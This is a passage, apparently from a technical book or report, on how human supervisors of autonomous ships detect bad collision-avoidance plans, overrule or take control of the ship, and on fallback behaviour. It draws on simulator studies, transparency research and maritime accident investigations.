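Gusev, Tufte and colleagues at NTNU went further and built a workstation called Prometheus, which they presented in 2025. It began as a single screen in a van. After seven rounds of design, with feedback from operators, usability tests and biometric measurements, it was a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, controls that give feedback by touch, and sound that seems to come from the direction of its source. Christensen and colleagues, who adapted it for their own experiments, describe its camera-first view and explicit cues about the mode and who has control. Operators can use those cues to answer the first question in the table, and the panorama and sound replace part of what an officer gets from standing on a bridge.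 The display leaves 135 degrees uncovered, so a vessel coming up from behind has to be shown elsewhere.

After the trial on the ferry milliAmpere1, Ocean Autonomy Cluster reported that the wide display, the sound and the controls substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load, but its article doesn't give the number of participants or any measurements. In a separate demonstration, Gusev's team steered the ferry from the shore laboratory over a 5G mobile network, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Remotely Controlled Ferry Demonstrated at Nyhavna*. This showed that the network could carry the control signals, but it can't show how fast someone builds a picture of the traffic after an alarm, because a person who steers from the start already has one.

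Christensen and colleagues came closer to that situation. In their harbour trial, the system raised an alert, the vessel carried out a cautious manoeuvre, and a person at the workstation took over with a joystick. They also studied the handover screen, but to improve its design rather than to measure its effect. The trial and the study each involved a single vessel, so nobody had to stop following one ship's traffic and learn another's.

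### The first 60 seconds of a crossing

The following illustrative script returns to the crossing example ten minutes after the ships were 5 miles apart. The supervisor's ship is still heading north at 12 knots. The other ship, heading west at 10 knots, is 2.4 miles away and 34 degrees to the right. If neither changes course, they will pass 0.26 miles apart in nine minutes. The weather is clear, a shoal lies half a mile to the west, and the water to the east is deep.

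The navigation system was about to turn the ship 30 degrees to starboard when its camera program flagged an object 25 degrees to the right that it couldn't classify. The system suspended the turn and alerted the supervisor. The object is a wooden fishing boat, 1.2 miles away and almost stationary. It has no AIS, and the radar hasn't detected it.

| Seconds | What the supervisor finds out | What she does if she skips this step |
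| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | Mode indicator: the system is steering north and has suspended its turn. | She waits for the turn, and nobody makes it. |
| 5–15 | Radar: the crossing ship will be closest in nine minutes, at 0.26 miles. | She looks only at the unknown object, sees that the present course clears it, and changes nothing. |
| 15–25 | Radar and cameras: both ships are under engine power and the other is to starboard, so her ship must give way. | She holds her course and expects the other ship to turn. |
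| 25–35 | Chart: there is a shoal to port and deep water to starboard. | She turns 30 degrees to port and runs aground about five minutes later. |
| 35–45 | Radar track and radio: the other ship is holding its course, as Rule 17 requires, and nobody has called. | She turns only 10 degrees, expecting the other ship to turn too, and passes less than half a mile from it. |
| 45–60 | Zoomed camera: the object is a fishing boat, and the radar shows nothing there. | She makes the 30-degree turn and heads straight for the boat. |

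After 60 seconds she orders a turn of 60 degrees to starboard. If the ship turned instantly, it would pass 1.4 miles from the crossing ship and half a mile from the fishing boat. She can only estimate the boat's distance from the camera image, but she can read its direction accurately, and the larger turn puts the boat 30 degrees off the port bow.

The first three omissions all lead her to keep the ship on its course, so an investigator would find no wrong order in a log of her commands and would need to know what she had looked at. A display like Porathe's could show the answers to those three questions on one screen. The fishing boat is harder, because she has to notice that the camera and the radar disagree and then believe the camera.

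A minute is also quick for someone who was busy with another ship, and her picture of the traffic goes out of date while she builds it, because the ship covers a fifth of a mile every minute. If she takes three minutes and then orders the same 60-degree turn, the ship will pass within 300 metres of the fishing boat even if it turns instantly. A real ship takes time to turn and would pass closer, so she has to look at the boat again before she gives the order.

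## Deciding whether to overrule the ship's planned manoeuvre

Once the supervisor knows what the traffic is doing, she has to compare it with what the ship is about to do. The ship has usually already planned a manoeuvre and will carry it out unless she stops it. She can err by leaving a bad plan alone or by replacing a sound plan with a worse one. Designers easily overlook unneeded interventions because they think of the supervisor as a safeguard, and a safeguard that acts too often seems harmless.

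### Measuring both kinds of error

Every decision falls into one of four groups:

| | The plan was bad | The plan was sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supervisor intervened in time | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| The supervisor did not intervene, or intervened too late | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Researchers calculate three measures from the counts:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad plans that the supervisor stops in time

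specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of sound plans that she leaves alone

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all decisions

A supervisor who always takes over has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero, and one who never takes over has the reverse. Accuracy combines the two measures, but it depends heavily on the proportion of bad plans. A supervisor who never takes over is 99.5 percent accurate if one plan in 200 is bad, but only 50 percent accurate in a test where half the plans are bad. Reports of accuracy should therefore also give the proportion of bad plans.

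### Seven officers in a Norwegian fjord

The Norwegian simulator experiment with the one- to two-minute warning measured both kinds of error. Seven second-year deck officers each went through the same eight traffic situations in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers chose difficult situations from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden. In several of these situations, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs.

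An extra chart display on the bridge showed the original route and the planned deviation as a line of waypoints. It did not show the reasons for the plan. Some plans were good and others were dangerous or clumsy. Sometimes the plan was to hold course and speed because another ship had to give way.

In one of the situations, the ship had to give way to a ferry crossing from starboard, while a vessel to port had to keep clear of the ship. A third vessel posed no risk. The planned turn took the ship behind the ferry, as the COLREGs require, so the right response was to let the manoeuvre go ahead.

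Three independent experts supplied the right answers. Under the researchers' method, experts get all the relevant information, which can include a replay of the encounter, and the researchers exclude any situation on which the experts disagree. An officer with a minute or two and a line on a chart knew much less, so a "false positive" may have been a reasonable decision at the time. Excluding these situations also removes the borderline cases, which would probably give a supervisor at sea the most trouble.

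The experts wanted an intervention in four of the eight situations. Five officers overruled the same sound plan, and one officer overruled at least two other sound plans, so at least seven of the 28 decisions on sound plans were unneeded interventions. The officers happened to miss the same number of necessary interventions, which made sensitivity, specificity and accuracy equal. All three were at most 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for tossing a coin.

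Results varied between situations. All seven officers intervened in one where the plan was bad, but only two of the seven left the plan alone in another where it was sound, an accuracy of 29 percent. In the second situation, a ferry that was entitled to hold its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, so an officer who expected it to follow Rule 15 would have predicted the traffic wrongly. These rates are very rough because there were only seven officers. Two out of seven is compatible with a true rate between 4 and 71 percent.

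The officers also varied in how often they intervened. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, stopping all four bad plans (a sensitivity of 100 percent) but also three of the four sound ones (a specificity of 25 percent). Five of this officer's eight decisions were right, an accuracy of 63 percent. On a test that counted only the dangerous manoeuvres stopped, this officer would have earned the top score. Another officer intervened only twice, so could have stopped at most half of the bad plans.

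Some of the unneeded interventions had little to do with judgement. Several officers said afterwards that they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. The quickest intervention came after 15 seconds. The system had no way to approve a plan and start it immediately, so officers who didn't want to wait had to take over. Porathe's display lets the supervisor order the planned manoeuvre sooner, and a similar button would turn some of these interventions into approvals.

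Other interventions did harm. Two of the five officers who overruled the sound plan in the ferry and cruise ship encounter brought the ship unsafely close to another vessel, which is known as a close-quarters situation. Neither noticed, and in interviews after the runs both still believed they had understood the situation and acted adequately. A supervisor who does not notice such a mistake will not report it, and cannot learn from it unless somebody replays the encounter with her.

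The researchers also asked the officers how well they had understood the reasoning behind the ship's suggestions. Officers who felt they understood less did not clearly intervene more often, although Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset write in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* that people are often reluctant to rely on systems they do not fully understand. The researchers also found no correlation between how well officers felt they understood and how accurate they were. If each officer counts once, only a correlation above about 0.75 would have stood out from chance, so a moderate link could still exist. Even so, a supervisor who says she understood the plan has not shown that she would have caught a bad one.

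The officers were used to simulators but had never worked with this system, and they might improve with practice. The researchers also chose difficult situations on purpose. In the simple situations, where an officer could tell the reason for the manoeuvre from the planned path, supervision worked well.

### When supervision costs more than it saves

In the earlier illustration, a trigger raised 1,090 alarms in 20,000 encounters, and 95 of them were real. Suppose the ship's plan was sound in the other 995, and the supervisor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 75 percent, the most the Norwegian officers can have achieved. She would stop 71 of the 95 bad plans but also overrule 249 sound ones, about three and a half for every bad plan stopped. A supervisor like the officer who intervened in seven of eight situations would stop all 95 bad plans and overrule 746 sound ones.

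Whether she makes the ship safer depends on how many of her 249 unneeded interventions go wrong. If 5 percent create a danger as serious as a bad plan would, she causes about 12 dangerous situations and prevents 71. At 29 percent, she causes about as many as she prevents. Two out of five unneeded interventions went wrong in the ferry and cruise ship encounter, but that is a small sample from one difficult situation, and the usual rate should be much lower.

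The net benefit of overruling the ship shrinks as its navigation system improves. With the improved system in the same illustration, the trigger raises 19 real alarms and 999 false ones. The same supervisor stops 14 bad plans and overrules 250 sound ones. If 5 percent of the overrides of sound plans go wrong, she causes 12 or 13 dangerous situations while preventing 14. Her judgement is as good as before, but there are fewer bad plans for her to catch. If an owner upgrades the software but keeps the old rules for intervening, the supervisor could end up adding almost nothing to safety.

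### What the ship can show about its plan

Many researchers hope that supervisors will judge plans better if they can see how the ship arrived at them. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, point out that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings. A remote-control system can be called transparent when the operator hardly notices it, because she seems to be handling the distant object directly. For a supervisor, transparency means being able to see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

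Showing a supervisor everything at once would overwhelm her. The ship detects objects, analyses the risk and then decides what to do. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues present these steps in reverse, starting with the decision, because they argue that a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship can avoid the collision at all.

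In their example, the autonomous ship is meeting another ship head-on. The basic display shows the autonomous ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps, indicates a 12-degree turn to starboard, and labels the ship "GW" for give way. A fuller version adds the analysis, colouring the ship on a collision course red and another relevant ship orange, naming the type of encounter, and marking the directions in which the autonomous ship has room to turn. The most detailed version also shows every object the system has detected, how it has classified each one, and whether the sensors are working.

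A display can also show the manoeuvres that the planner rejected. The table applies all this to the crossing example from the beginning, when the ships are 5 miles apart. It adds a wooden fishing boat that is on the ship's new course and that no sensor has detected.

| What the display shows | In the crossing example | An error it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned path | Turn 30 degrees to starboard and pass astern | A turn towards a shoal |
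| Risk and reasons | CPA distance 0.26 miles in 19 minutes; crossing; own ship gives way | A trawler treated as a cargo ship |
| Detected objects | The crossing ship and nothing else | The missing fishing boat |
| Rejected alternatives | A turn to port would cross ahead of the other ship | A safe option wrongly ruled out |

The rest of the display would look sensible, so only the row listing the detected objects can help her with the fishing boat, and only if she compares it with a camera image or the view from the bridge.

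A planner that adds up penalties can list them as reasons for its chosen manoeuvre, but one that has learned by trial and error in simulations may offer nothing a person could read. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* presents a learned system that addresses this problem by dividing the job into sub-tasks, so that people can follow how it reaches a decision.

In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (2023), van de Merwe also lists limits to transparency. The supervisor can miss useful information among the rest, particularly if it is separate from the display she normally uses. Transparency also has little effect if she has no means of control.

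### Do supervisors do better when they can see more?

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 controlled experiments on transparency. Nine were military, many of them about drones, and none was about ships. People who could see more of how the automation worked tended to have better situation awareness and perform better. For people who responded to the system's proposals or supervised it, these gains came without extra mental workload. But results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display, so we can infer little about any particular ship from the average.

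Van de Merwe then led an experiment on ships, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024). In 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, 34 navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment used four levels of transparency, which varied how much navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

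More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and lengthened the time needed to understand the system, whatever the display showed. The exception was the second level of situation awareness, understanding what the situation means. When navigators could see the system's reasoning, those in complex traffic understood it about as well as those in simple traffic.

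When the display included the system's reasoning, navigators also took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about using such displays where time is short. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that brings these studies together, reports "effects on SA and task performance". One of those effects was this delay, though a hurried reader could take the phrase to mean that performance improved.

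The navigators had to interpret the system's information, which is easier than deciding whether to overrule it, because a supervisor can understand a bad plan and still accept it. The traffic that van de Merwe and colleagues prepared for this research was also simpler than traffic in a busy fjord. "High complexity" meant that obstacles blocked some of the ship's avoiding manoeuvres, and the ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time. The Norwegian officers performed worst when several ships affected each other.

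In another simulator study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) gave nautical students and licensed navigators layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and measured their situation awareness with a standard questioning technique. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness evenly across its three levels, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. Passivity does harm only when the plan is bad, so tests of such displays should separate the results for good and bad plans.

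Outside shipping, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with plant operators. Transparency helped in the two where automation ran individual components. It did not help in the third, where the automation ran whole procedures and had its own display. A collision avoidance system that assesses traffic, makes a plan and steers is closer to the third case.

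### "Why this manoeuvre and not that one?"

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had expected, and rarely want every cause. An officer who would have slowed down wants to know why the ship is turning instead. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that gives explanations of this kind, which researchers call contrastive.

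The method works with planners that add up the penalties for each manoeuvre and pick the one with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the program compares it with the original route and with one alternative, such as the best available turn to port. It calculates how much lower the chosen manoeuvre scores on each penalty and reports only the penalty with the largest difference. It then replaces the score with something a navigator can use, such as a passing distance or the number of a COLREGs rule.

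The method can be tried on the crossing example, with invented penalties:

| Penalty | Turn 30° to starboard (planned) | Hold course | Turn 30° to port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision risk | 5 | 60 | 8 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Leaving the route | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 80 | 60 |

The planned manoeuvre's biggest gain over holding course is in its collision risk score (55 points), so the display would show that the ship passes at 1.72 miles instead of 0.26. Its biggest gain over the turn to port is in its COLREGs score (40 points), so the display would cite Rule 15. The supervisor would read two short sentences instead of nine scores.

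With this selection, the program can always find a reason for its plan, even if the plan is terrible. The planned manoeuvre has the lowest total, so unless there is a tie, it must beat any alternative on at least one penalty. The selection also leaves out every penalty on which the alternative was better, such as the 12 points for leaving the route. If the fishing boat is missing from the system's data, all nine scores stay the same, and so does the explanation. The supervisor would read that the ship will pass at a comfortable 1.72 miles while it heads for the boat. A designer could reduce this problem by also showing the strongest point against the plan, but that would not reveal the boat either.

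Jose and colleagues tested the display with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos, two with one other vessel and two with several, and decided whether to accept the plan. They could pause and rewind. The simulated ship was a very agile 8-metre boat that had perfect data on the other vessels' positions, and there were no grounding hazards.

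All four mariners accepted both plans in the single-vessel encounters. In the video with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined the plan. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and then make a manoeuvre that departs from the COLREGs. One declined the plan in the remaining video. The mariners accepted 12 of 16 plans, but nobody had established which plans should have been accepted, so the figure measures their willingness to accept the ship's plans.

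The mariners rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One mariner paid little attention to the explanation in the first video because the planned path already made sense. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved.

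Nobody in the trial watched the same encounters without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations led to better decisions. Jose and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people often like a new tool because it is new.

### Trusting the ship too much or too little

The two kinds of intervention error often go with two kinds of misplaced trust. According to *When to Trust the Machine*, over-trust leads people to accept wrong recommendations, while under-trust leads them to ignore good ones. Trust is "calibrated" when people rely on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. The same paper cites research in which trust fell faster after errors than it rose after successes. A supervisor who has seen one alarming turn may therefore overrule sound plans long afterwards.

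Calibration is a good aim, but the supervisor also needs to know which plan to distrust. Suppose that 199 of a ship's 200 plans are sound and that she accepts exactly 199. Her overall reliance matches the ship's reliability, but if she picks the one to overrule at random, she will almost certainly overrule a sound plan and let the bad one through.

In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested whether displaying a decision aid's confidence helped people in a simple ship-avoidance task. The aid was highly reliable but sometimes wrong, and people who followed its advice passed other ships at safer distances. In some trials, it also displayed a confidence figure that reflected how difficult the encounter was. This made people no more likely to follow the advice, and their manoeuvres were no safer. A supervisor can learn from a single figure that something may be wrong,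 but not what to check.

Mariners worry more about over-trust. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed professional seafarers and nautical students, mostly through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. They first assessed still images of an easy encounter and a crowded one by themselves, then saw an "assistant's" decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers had prepared the assistant's output by hand to match the correct answer.

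On a five-point scale, respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable (median 2), but were neutral about positive statements of trust (median 3). Trust was about the same in the easy and the crowded encounter. Older or more experienced respondents did not trust it significantly less, although the difference between age groups came close to significance in the crowded encounter (p = 0.062). Few said the assistant had changed what they intended to do, but they had little reason to change, since it was always right and most of them had already chosen well.

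In written comments, several respondents expected the assistant to help young officers gain confidence. Others feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself", that juniors would no longer learn to judge traffic, or that a failed sensor would produce wrong advice. The survey can't show whether these fears are justified, because the assistant never gave bad advice. The 100 people who dropped out may also have liked the assistant less than those who stayed.

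### Whether an explanation is worth the reading time

The evidence supports the objection that explanations take time. Navigators took longer when they could see the reasoning, and the mariners who tried contrastive explanations noticed the extra load. A supervisor shouldn't be reading at all when the boat is travelling at 20 knots with 22 seconds to spare. In the head-on meeting of two large ships, the supervisor has eight minutes and can easily spend half a minute understanding the plan. With the one to two minutes available in the Norwegian experiment, the explanation's length and timing matter.

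One way to give the supervisor more time to read an explanation of the manoeuvre is to prepare it early. Jose and colleagues' program simulates future traffic in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the route, then explains that manoeuvre before the ship begins it. However, this explanation relies on a longer prediction and may be out of date by the time the ship turns.

Another option is to show an explanation only when the supervisor asks for one, which Jose and colleagues suggest because simple encounters rarely need it. This spares her a lot of reading but assumes that she knows when she needs help, which the Norwegian results give little reason to believe. The two officers who steered into close-quarters situations were satisfied with their understanding and would probably not have asked. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces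 for Automation Transparency* proposes that the system use estimates of the operator's mental state to decide what to explain and when. Until such estimates are reliable, a simpler rule may be enough, such as showing the reasons automatically whenever more than one vessel affects the plan.

The objection about misplaced trust is harder to answer. A supervisor could accept a wrong plan that she would otherwise have checked again, because the reason given for it is fluent. None of these ship studies seems to have measured how often that happens. Hiding the reasons would still be a mistake, since the Norwegian officers saw none and left bad plans in place anyway. But a designer can favour information that the supervisor is able to check, such as a list of detected vessels, which she can compare with the camera image in a few seconds, over information she can't, such as a penalty score. Daronnat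 (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, also found that descriptive explanations had a better effect on people than prescriptive ones.

The Norwegian researchers have proposed a direct test that compares how accurately supervisors intervene when the system has missed a vessel, once with only the planned path on the chart and once with the detected vessels marked as well. The test should also include many sound plans. Otherwise, a display that merely makes supervisors nervous would look like a success, because they would overrule both good and bad plans more often.

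## Taking control, manoeuvring, and what happens if nobody does

A supervisor who has decided to override the ship still has to take control and manoeuvre it. The table lists the steps from taking control to handing it back, with a typical error at each step and the sign that should make her suspect it.

| Step | Typical error | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim control | She moves the controls while the ship is still in automatic mode | Heading and speed don't follow her orders |
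| Confirm that the ship has accepted | She assumes the transfer worked | The rudder or engine does something she didn't order |
| Choose a first action | She reverses a turn the ship has already begun | The predicted passing distance shrinks |
| Make it large enough to see | She makes several small changes | The other ship calls, or sounds five short blasts |
| Check its effect | She checks the order and not the ship | The rudder has moved but the heading hasn't |
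| Tell other vessels | She calls "ship on my port side" and the wrong one answers | The vessel she is watching does something else |
| Hand control back | She does it before the other ship is past and clear | The ship turns back towards the other vessel |

### Getting the ship to obey

The New Zealand navy lost HMNZS Manawanui in October 2024 while the ship was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. The crew on the bridge tried to turn away from land with the azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to steer the ship. Schuler (2025) explains in *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* that their orders had no effect because they had left the autopilot engaged. The crew thought the thruster controls had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident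 released* (2024).

HMNZS Manawanui accelerated towards the reef and hit it at 11 knots. The crew took ten minutes to regain full control of the propulsion by disengaging the autopilot, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. The navy's chief said in gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* that the procedure for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check for manual control, but that nobody did.

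A ship in the wrong mode and a ship with broken steering look the same from the bridge, because neither turns when ordered. The mode should be checked first because that takes only seconds, and a ship at 11 knots covers 340 metres in a minute. For a supervisor ashore, it is also possible that the order never arrived. She can tell these causes apart if her workstation shows whether the ship received the order, which mode it is in, and whether the rudder moved.

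A supervisor can also cause trouble by changing something the automation relies on. On the fishing vessel Tremont, the mate adjusted the gyrocompass while the autopilot was steering by it. The autopilot responded to the altered heading and turned the vessel towards the container ship MSC Rita, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The ships collided, and the Tremont sank. A supervisor who relabels a misclassified vessel on her screen could trigger an unexpected turn in a similar way, so the system should show her its new plan before acting on it.

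The transfer itself can go wrong. In August 2023, the crew of the cargo ship BBC Africa switched the steering from the side of the bridge to the centre while leaving the Houston Ship Channel. gCaptain's *Micro Switch Failure Caused $1.1 Million Houston Ship Channel Collision, NTSB Finds* reports that the rudder swung hard to port against the helmsman's orders, probably because a small switch had failed. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) adds that the crew's delay in starting emergency steering contributed to the collision. A supervisor therefore needs to watch the rudder and engine for a few seconds after a transfer and have a second way to steer if either does not respond correctly.

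Even without a fault, the ship may lurch if its engine is at half ahead when control passes to a lever set at zero. Designers can prevent this by matching the supervisor's controls to the ship's current orders before the transfer, so that nothing changes until she moves them.

### Choosing an action and seeing it through

If the ship has already begun a sound turn when the supervisor takes control, her best first action is usually to continue it. In the original crossing example, a 30-degree turn to starboard lets the ship pass behind the other at a distance of 1.72 miles. If the supervisor takes control five minutes into that turn and steers 30 degrees to port of the original course, her ship crosses ahead of the other and they pass 0.43 miles apart. Either turn would have been large enough by itself, but the port turn undoes much of the starboard turn. Made at the start, the same port turn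 would have given a distance of 1.36 miles.

Slowing down gives the supervisor more time to think. If the ship could halve its speed at once in the same encounter, it would pass 1.89 miles from the other ship, slightly farther than with the turn. But a large ship needs minutes to lose that much speed, and the other officer sees its bow pointing the same way as before. A turn is easier to notice, especially at night. Ships show a green light to starboard and a red one to port, so the other officer would still see green after the supervisor's ship had turned 30 degrees, but would see red after about 40.

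A designer should also be careful with a button marked "hold". On a ferry it might mean holding position, while an officer who has to stand on would expect it to hold course and speed.

The supervisor then checks that the rudder has moved, the heading is changing, and the predicted passing distance is growing. These changes appear in that order, and the last may take a minute or two because the tracker registers turns late. If she looks only at the passing distance, she may conclude too soon that the turn isn't working and order more rudder. Crews can also get used to steering that responds badly, which the NTSB found contributed to the 2024 collision of the supply vessel Jack Edwards.

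Whoever takes control should call other vessels by name and give their own ship's position and intention, but the call must not delay the turn. The other vessels' crews may not know that anyone has taken control, and AIS doesn't show them the ship's next manoeuvre.

Before handing control back, the supervisor needs to see what the system will do next, because its stored route may lead straight back across the other ship's path. Some designs give her control when she touches the joystick and return it to the system when she lets go, so she could hand the ship back by accident while reaching for the radio.

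### A late takeover when the other ship should give way

Suppose the other ship in the crossing example comes from the west instead, 3 miles to port and 4 miles ahead, at 9 knots. The two ships are on a collision course and will meet in 20 minutes, closing at a quarter of a mile a minute. The other ship must give way, so what the supervisor may do under Rule 17 depends on when she takes over.

If she takes control with 20 minutes left, she has to hold course and speed, as the software was doing. She may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way. Many officers would say this was apparent with eight minutes left, the ships 2 miles apart and the bearing unchanged. A supervisor who has just arrived didn't see the previous 12 minutes, so her display should show the other ship's track over that time. If she acts at this stage, she should avoid turning to port, because the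 other officer may finally make the starboard turn he was required to make, and the ships would then turn towards each other.

She must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself, which depends on how that ship handles. A 340-metre ship that only just meets the IMO's limit for turning travels 0.8 miles before it has turned 90 degrees, which takes about five and a half minutes at 9 knots. Action is compulsory from about 1.4 miles for that ship, and from about 0.7 miles for one 173 metres long. She can read the other ship's length from AIS but will rarely know its turning circle, so she should assume it turns poorly.

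Waiting for the compulsory stage leaves her very little time. If her own ship is also 340 metres long, the same turn takes about four minutes at 12 knots, so she would have less than a minute and a half to order it.

### Steering through a delayed or broken link

A link delay affects steering more when the ship turns quickly. The 20-knot boat from the earlier example, with its turning radius of 40 metres, turns about 15 degrees a second. If the total delay is two seconds and the operator centres the helm when the screen shows the right heading, the boat overshoots by 29 degrees. The operator corrects the other way and overshoots again, so the boat weaves. The 340-metre ship turns only a third of a degree a second at 15 knots, so the same delay makes it overshoot by less than one degree.

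On a fast boat, ordering a heading is safer than moving the rudder because the onboard autopilot can stop the turn without waiting for the link. It is also safer if the link fails, because the boat settles on the ordered heading. With a rudder order, the boat would go round in circles if it kept following the last one it received.

The ship also needs a rule for how long to wait before treating the link as lost. If it waits ten seconds, the ship travels another 103 metres with nobody able to correct it. If it waits only half a second, brief gaps in the signal could make control switch back and forth.

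*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented accident. A remote operator is steering a crewless cargo ship when she sees that it will hit a crewed one. Just before she can act, the connection drops and the cargo ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The software fails to classify the other ship in time and does nothing. The other crew expects the cargo ship to follow the COLREGs and realises too late that it won't.

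In this case the software backs up the person, and it has to take over with poor sensors and no preparation. A supervisor who is steering remotely should therefore be able to see whether the autonomous mode would work if the link failed now. If it wouldn't, she should slow the ship or keep further from other traffic while she still can.

### Correcting the plan without taking the helm

A supervisor who takes full manual control has to do everything at once, whereas under shared control she changes or approves the manoeuvre and the software carries it out. *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a shared-control system based on velocity obstacles, the method that Patil and colleagues also use.

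The display is a chart with changes of heading along one axis and changes of speed along the other. A red area covers the combinations that lead to a collision, and an asterisk marks the system's choice. If the operator does nothing, the ship carries out that choice. She can pick any other point outside the red area, and an alarm warns her if she picks one inside it.

Huang and colleagues leave the COLREGs to the operator rather than building them into the software, arguing that navigators interpret the rules from experience and no program can list every permitted action. In their test encounter, a ship heading north at 10 knots has to give way to one heading south-west at the same speed. The planner proposes a turn to port, which the rules don't allow here. The operator chooses a starboard turn instead, and the ship follows it. The ship doesn't swing back to port at the next update, because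 the port turn is no longer the smallest change.

The operator can also help when the planner fails to find a safe manoeuvre. To make the calculation manageable, the planner replaces the curved edge of the red area with a straight line, which excludes some safe manoeuvres. It may then find none, even though the operator can see one on the chart.

The simulated ships avoided collision but sometimes steered back and forth, because small errors in the prediction kept moving the edge of the red area. This breaks Rule 8, which requires ships to avoid a series of small changes. Controlling the ship's course over the ground and total speed instead of its heading and forward speed reduced the weaving but didn't stop it. All the evidence comes from simulations, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure how quickly or how well people use the chart. They also suggest that an operator can postpone action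 until the system finds no safe manoeuvre left. This is poor advice for a give-way vessel, which has to act early, and it leaves no room for error.

Shared control works best when the supervisor disagrees with the decision but trusts the detection. If the ship has not detected a wooden fishing boat, the area leading to the boat stays white on the chart, and no alarm sounds when she picks a point there. She then has to enter the boat by hand, if the system allows it, or take the helm.

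The two forms of control can also overlap. On their research vessel, Christensen and colleagues add the orders of software and joystick together:

thrust = (1 − α) × software + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

The factor α rises from 0 to 1 as control passes to the person. This makes the change smooth, and the vessel returns to automatic control if the signal fails partway through. The paper describes this as immediate human authority, but the formula gives the supervisor less than that at first. If the software orders full thrust ahead and the supervisor pulls the joystick fully astern, the result at α = 0 is still half thrust ahead. The two orders cancel out only when α reaches one third. This hardly matters at the trial speed of 1 knot, but on a faster vessel the change would have to be very quick.

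### When nobody answers

If the supervisor doesn't respond, the ship has to keep itself safe. The 2024 draft of the IMO code requires a fallback state, lets a person override the navigation system at any time, and forbids the system from changing the voyage plan without approval. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the ship may only make short, pre-approved moves while it waits for a response.

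A car can often pull over and stop, but a ship has no hard shoulder. Each fallback is safe in some places and dangerous in others:

| Fallback | Can work when | Dangerous when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue as planned | The link has failed but the sensors work | The plan is the problem |
| Slow down | There is room and little traffic | Another ship expects this one to hold its speed |
| Stop and drift | The water is deep and open | Wind or current sets the ship towards a shoal |
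| Hold position with thrusters | The vessel has suitable thrusters | Something is approaching, or a fire is close by |
| Anchor | The water is shallow and the ship almost stopped | The water is deep or cables lie on the seabed |

Slowing down as a fallback can create a collision course where there was none. In the encounter with the ship from the west, suppose the other officer gives way as required, turning 30 degrees to starboard when the ships are 5 miles apart. He would pass a mile behind the autonomous ship. If the autonomous ship then loses contact with its supervisor and halves its speed to 6 knots, the passing distance falls to about 45 metres. The other officer would still have time to notice and turn again.

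A drifting ship can also run aground. At 2 knots, it reaches a shoal half a mile downwind in 15 minutes. A ship with an ordinary rudder loses most of its steering before then, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. The designer should therefore specify a sequence of fallbacks for each part of the route.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the next move

A fixed sequence of fallbacks can't account for situations such as a burning boat or a flag that warns of divers. In a December 2025 study, Christensen and colleagues asked whether a vision-language model (a program trained on many images and texts) could choose a cautious manoeuvre after the alarm sounds and before a human takes over.

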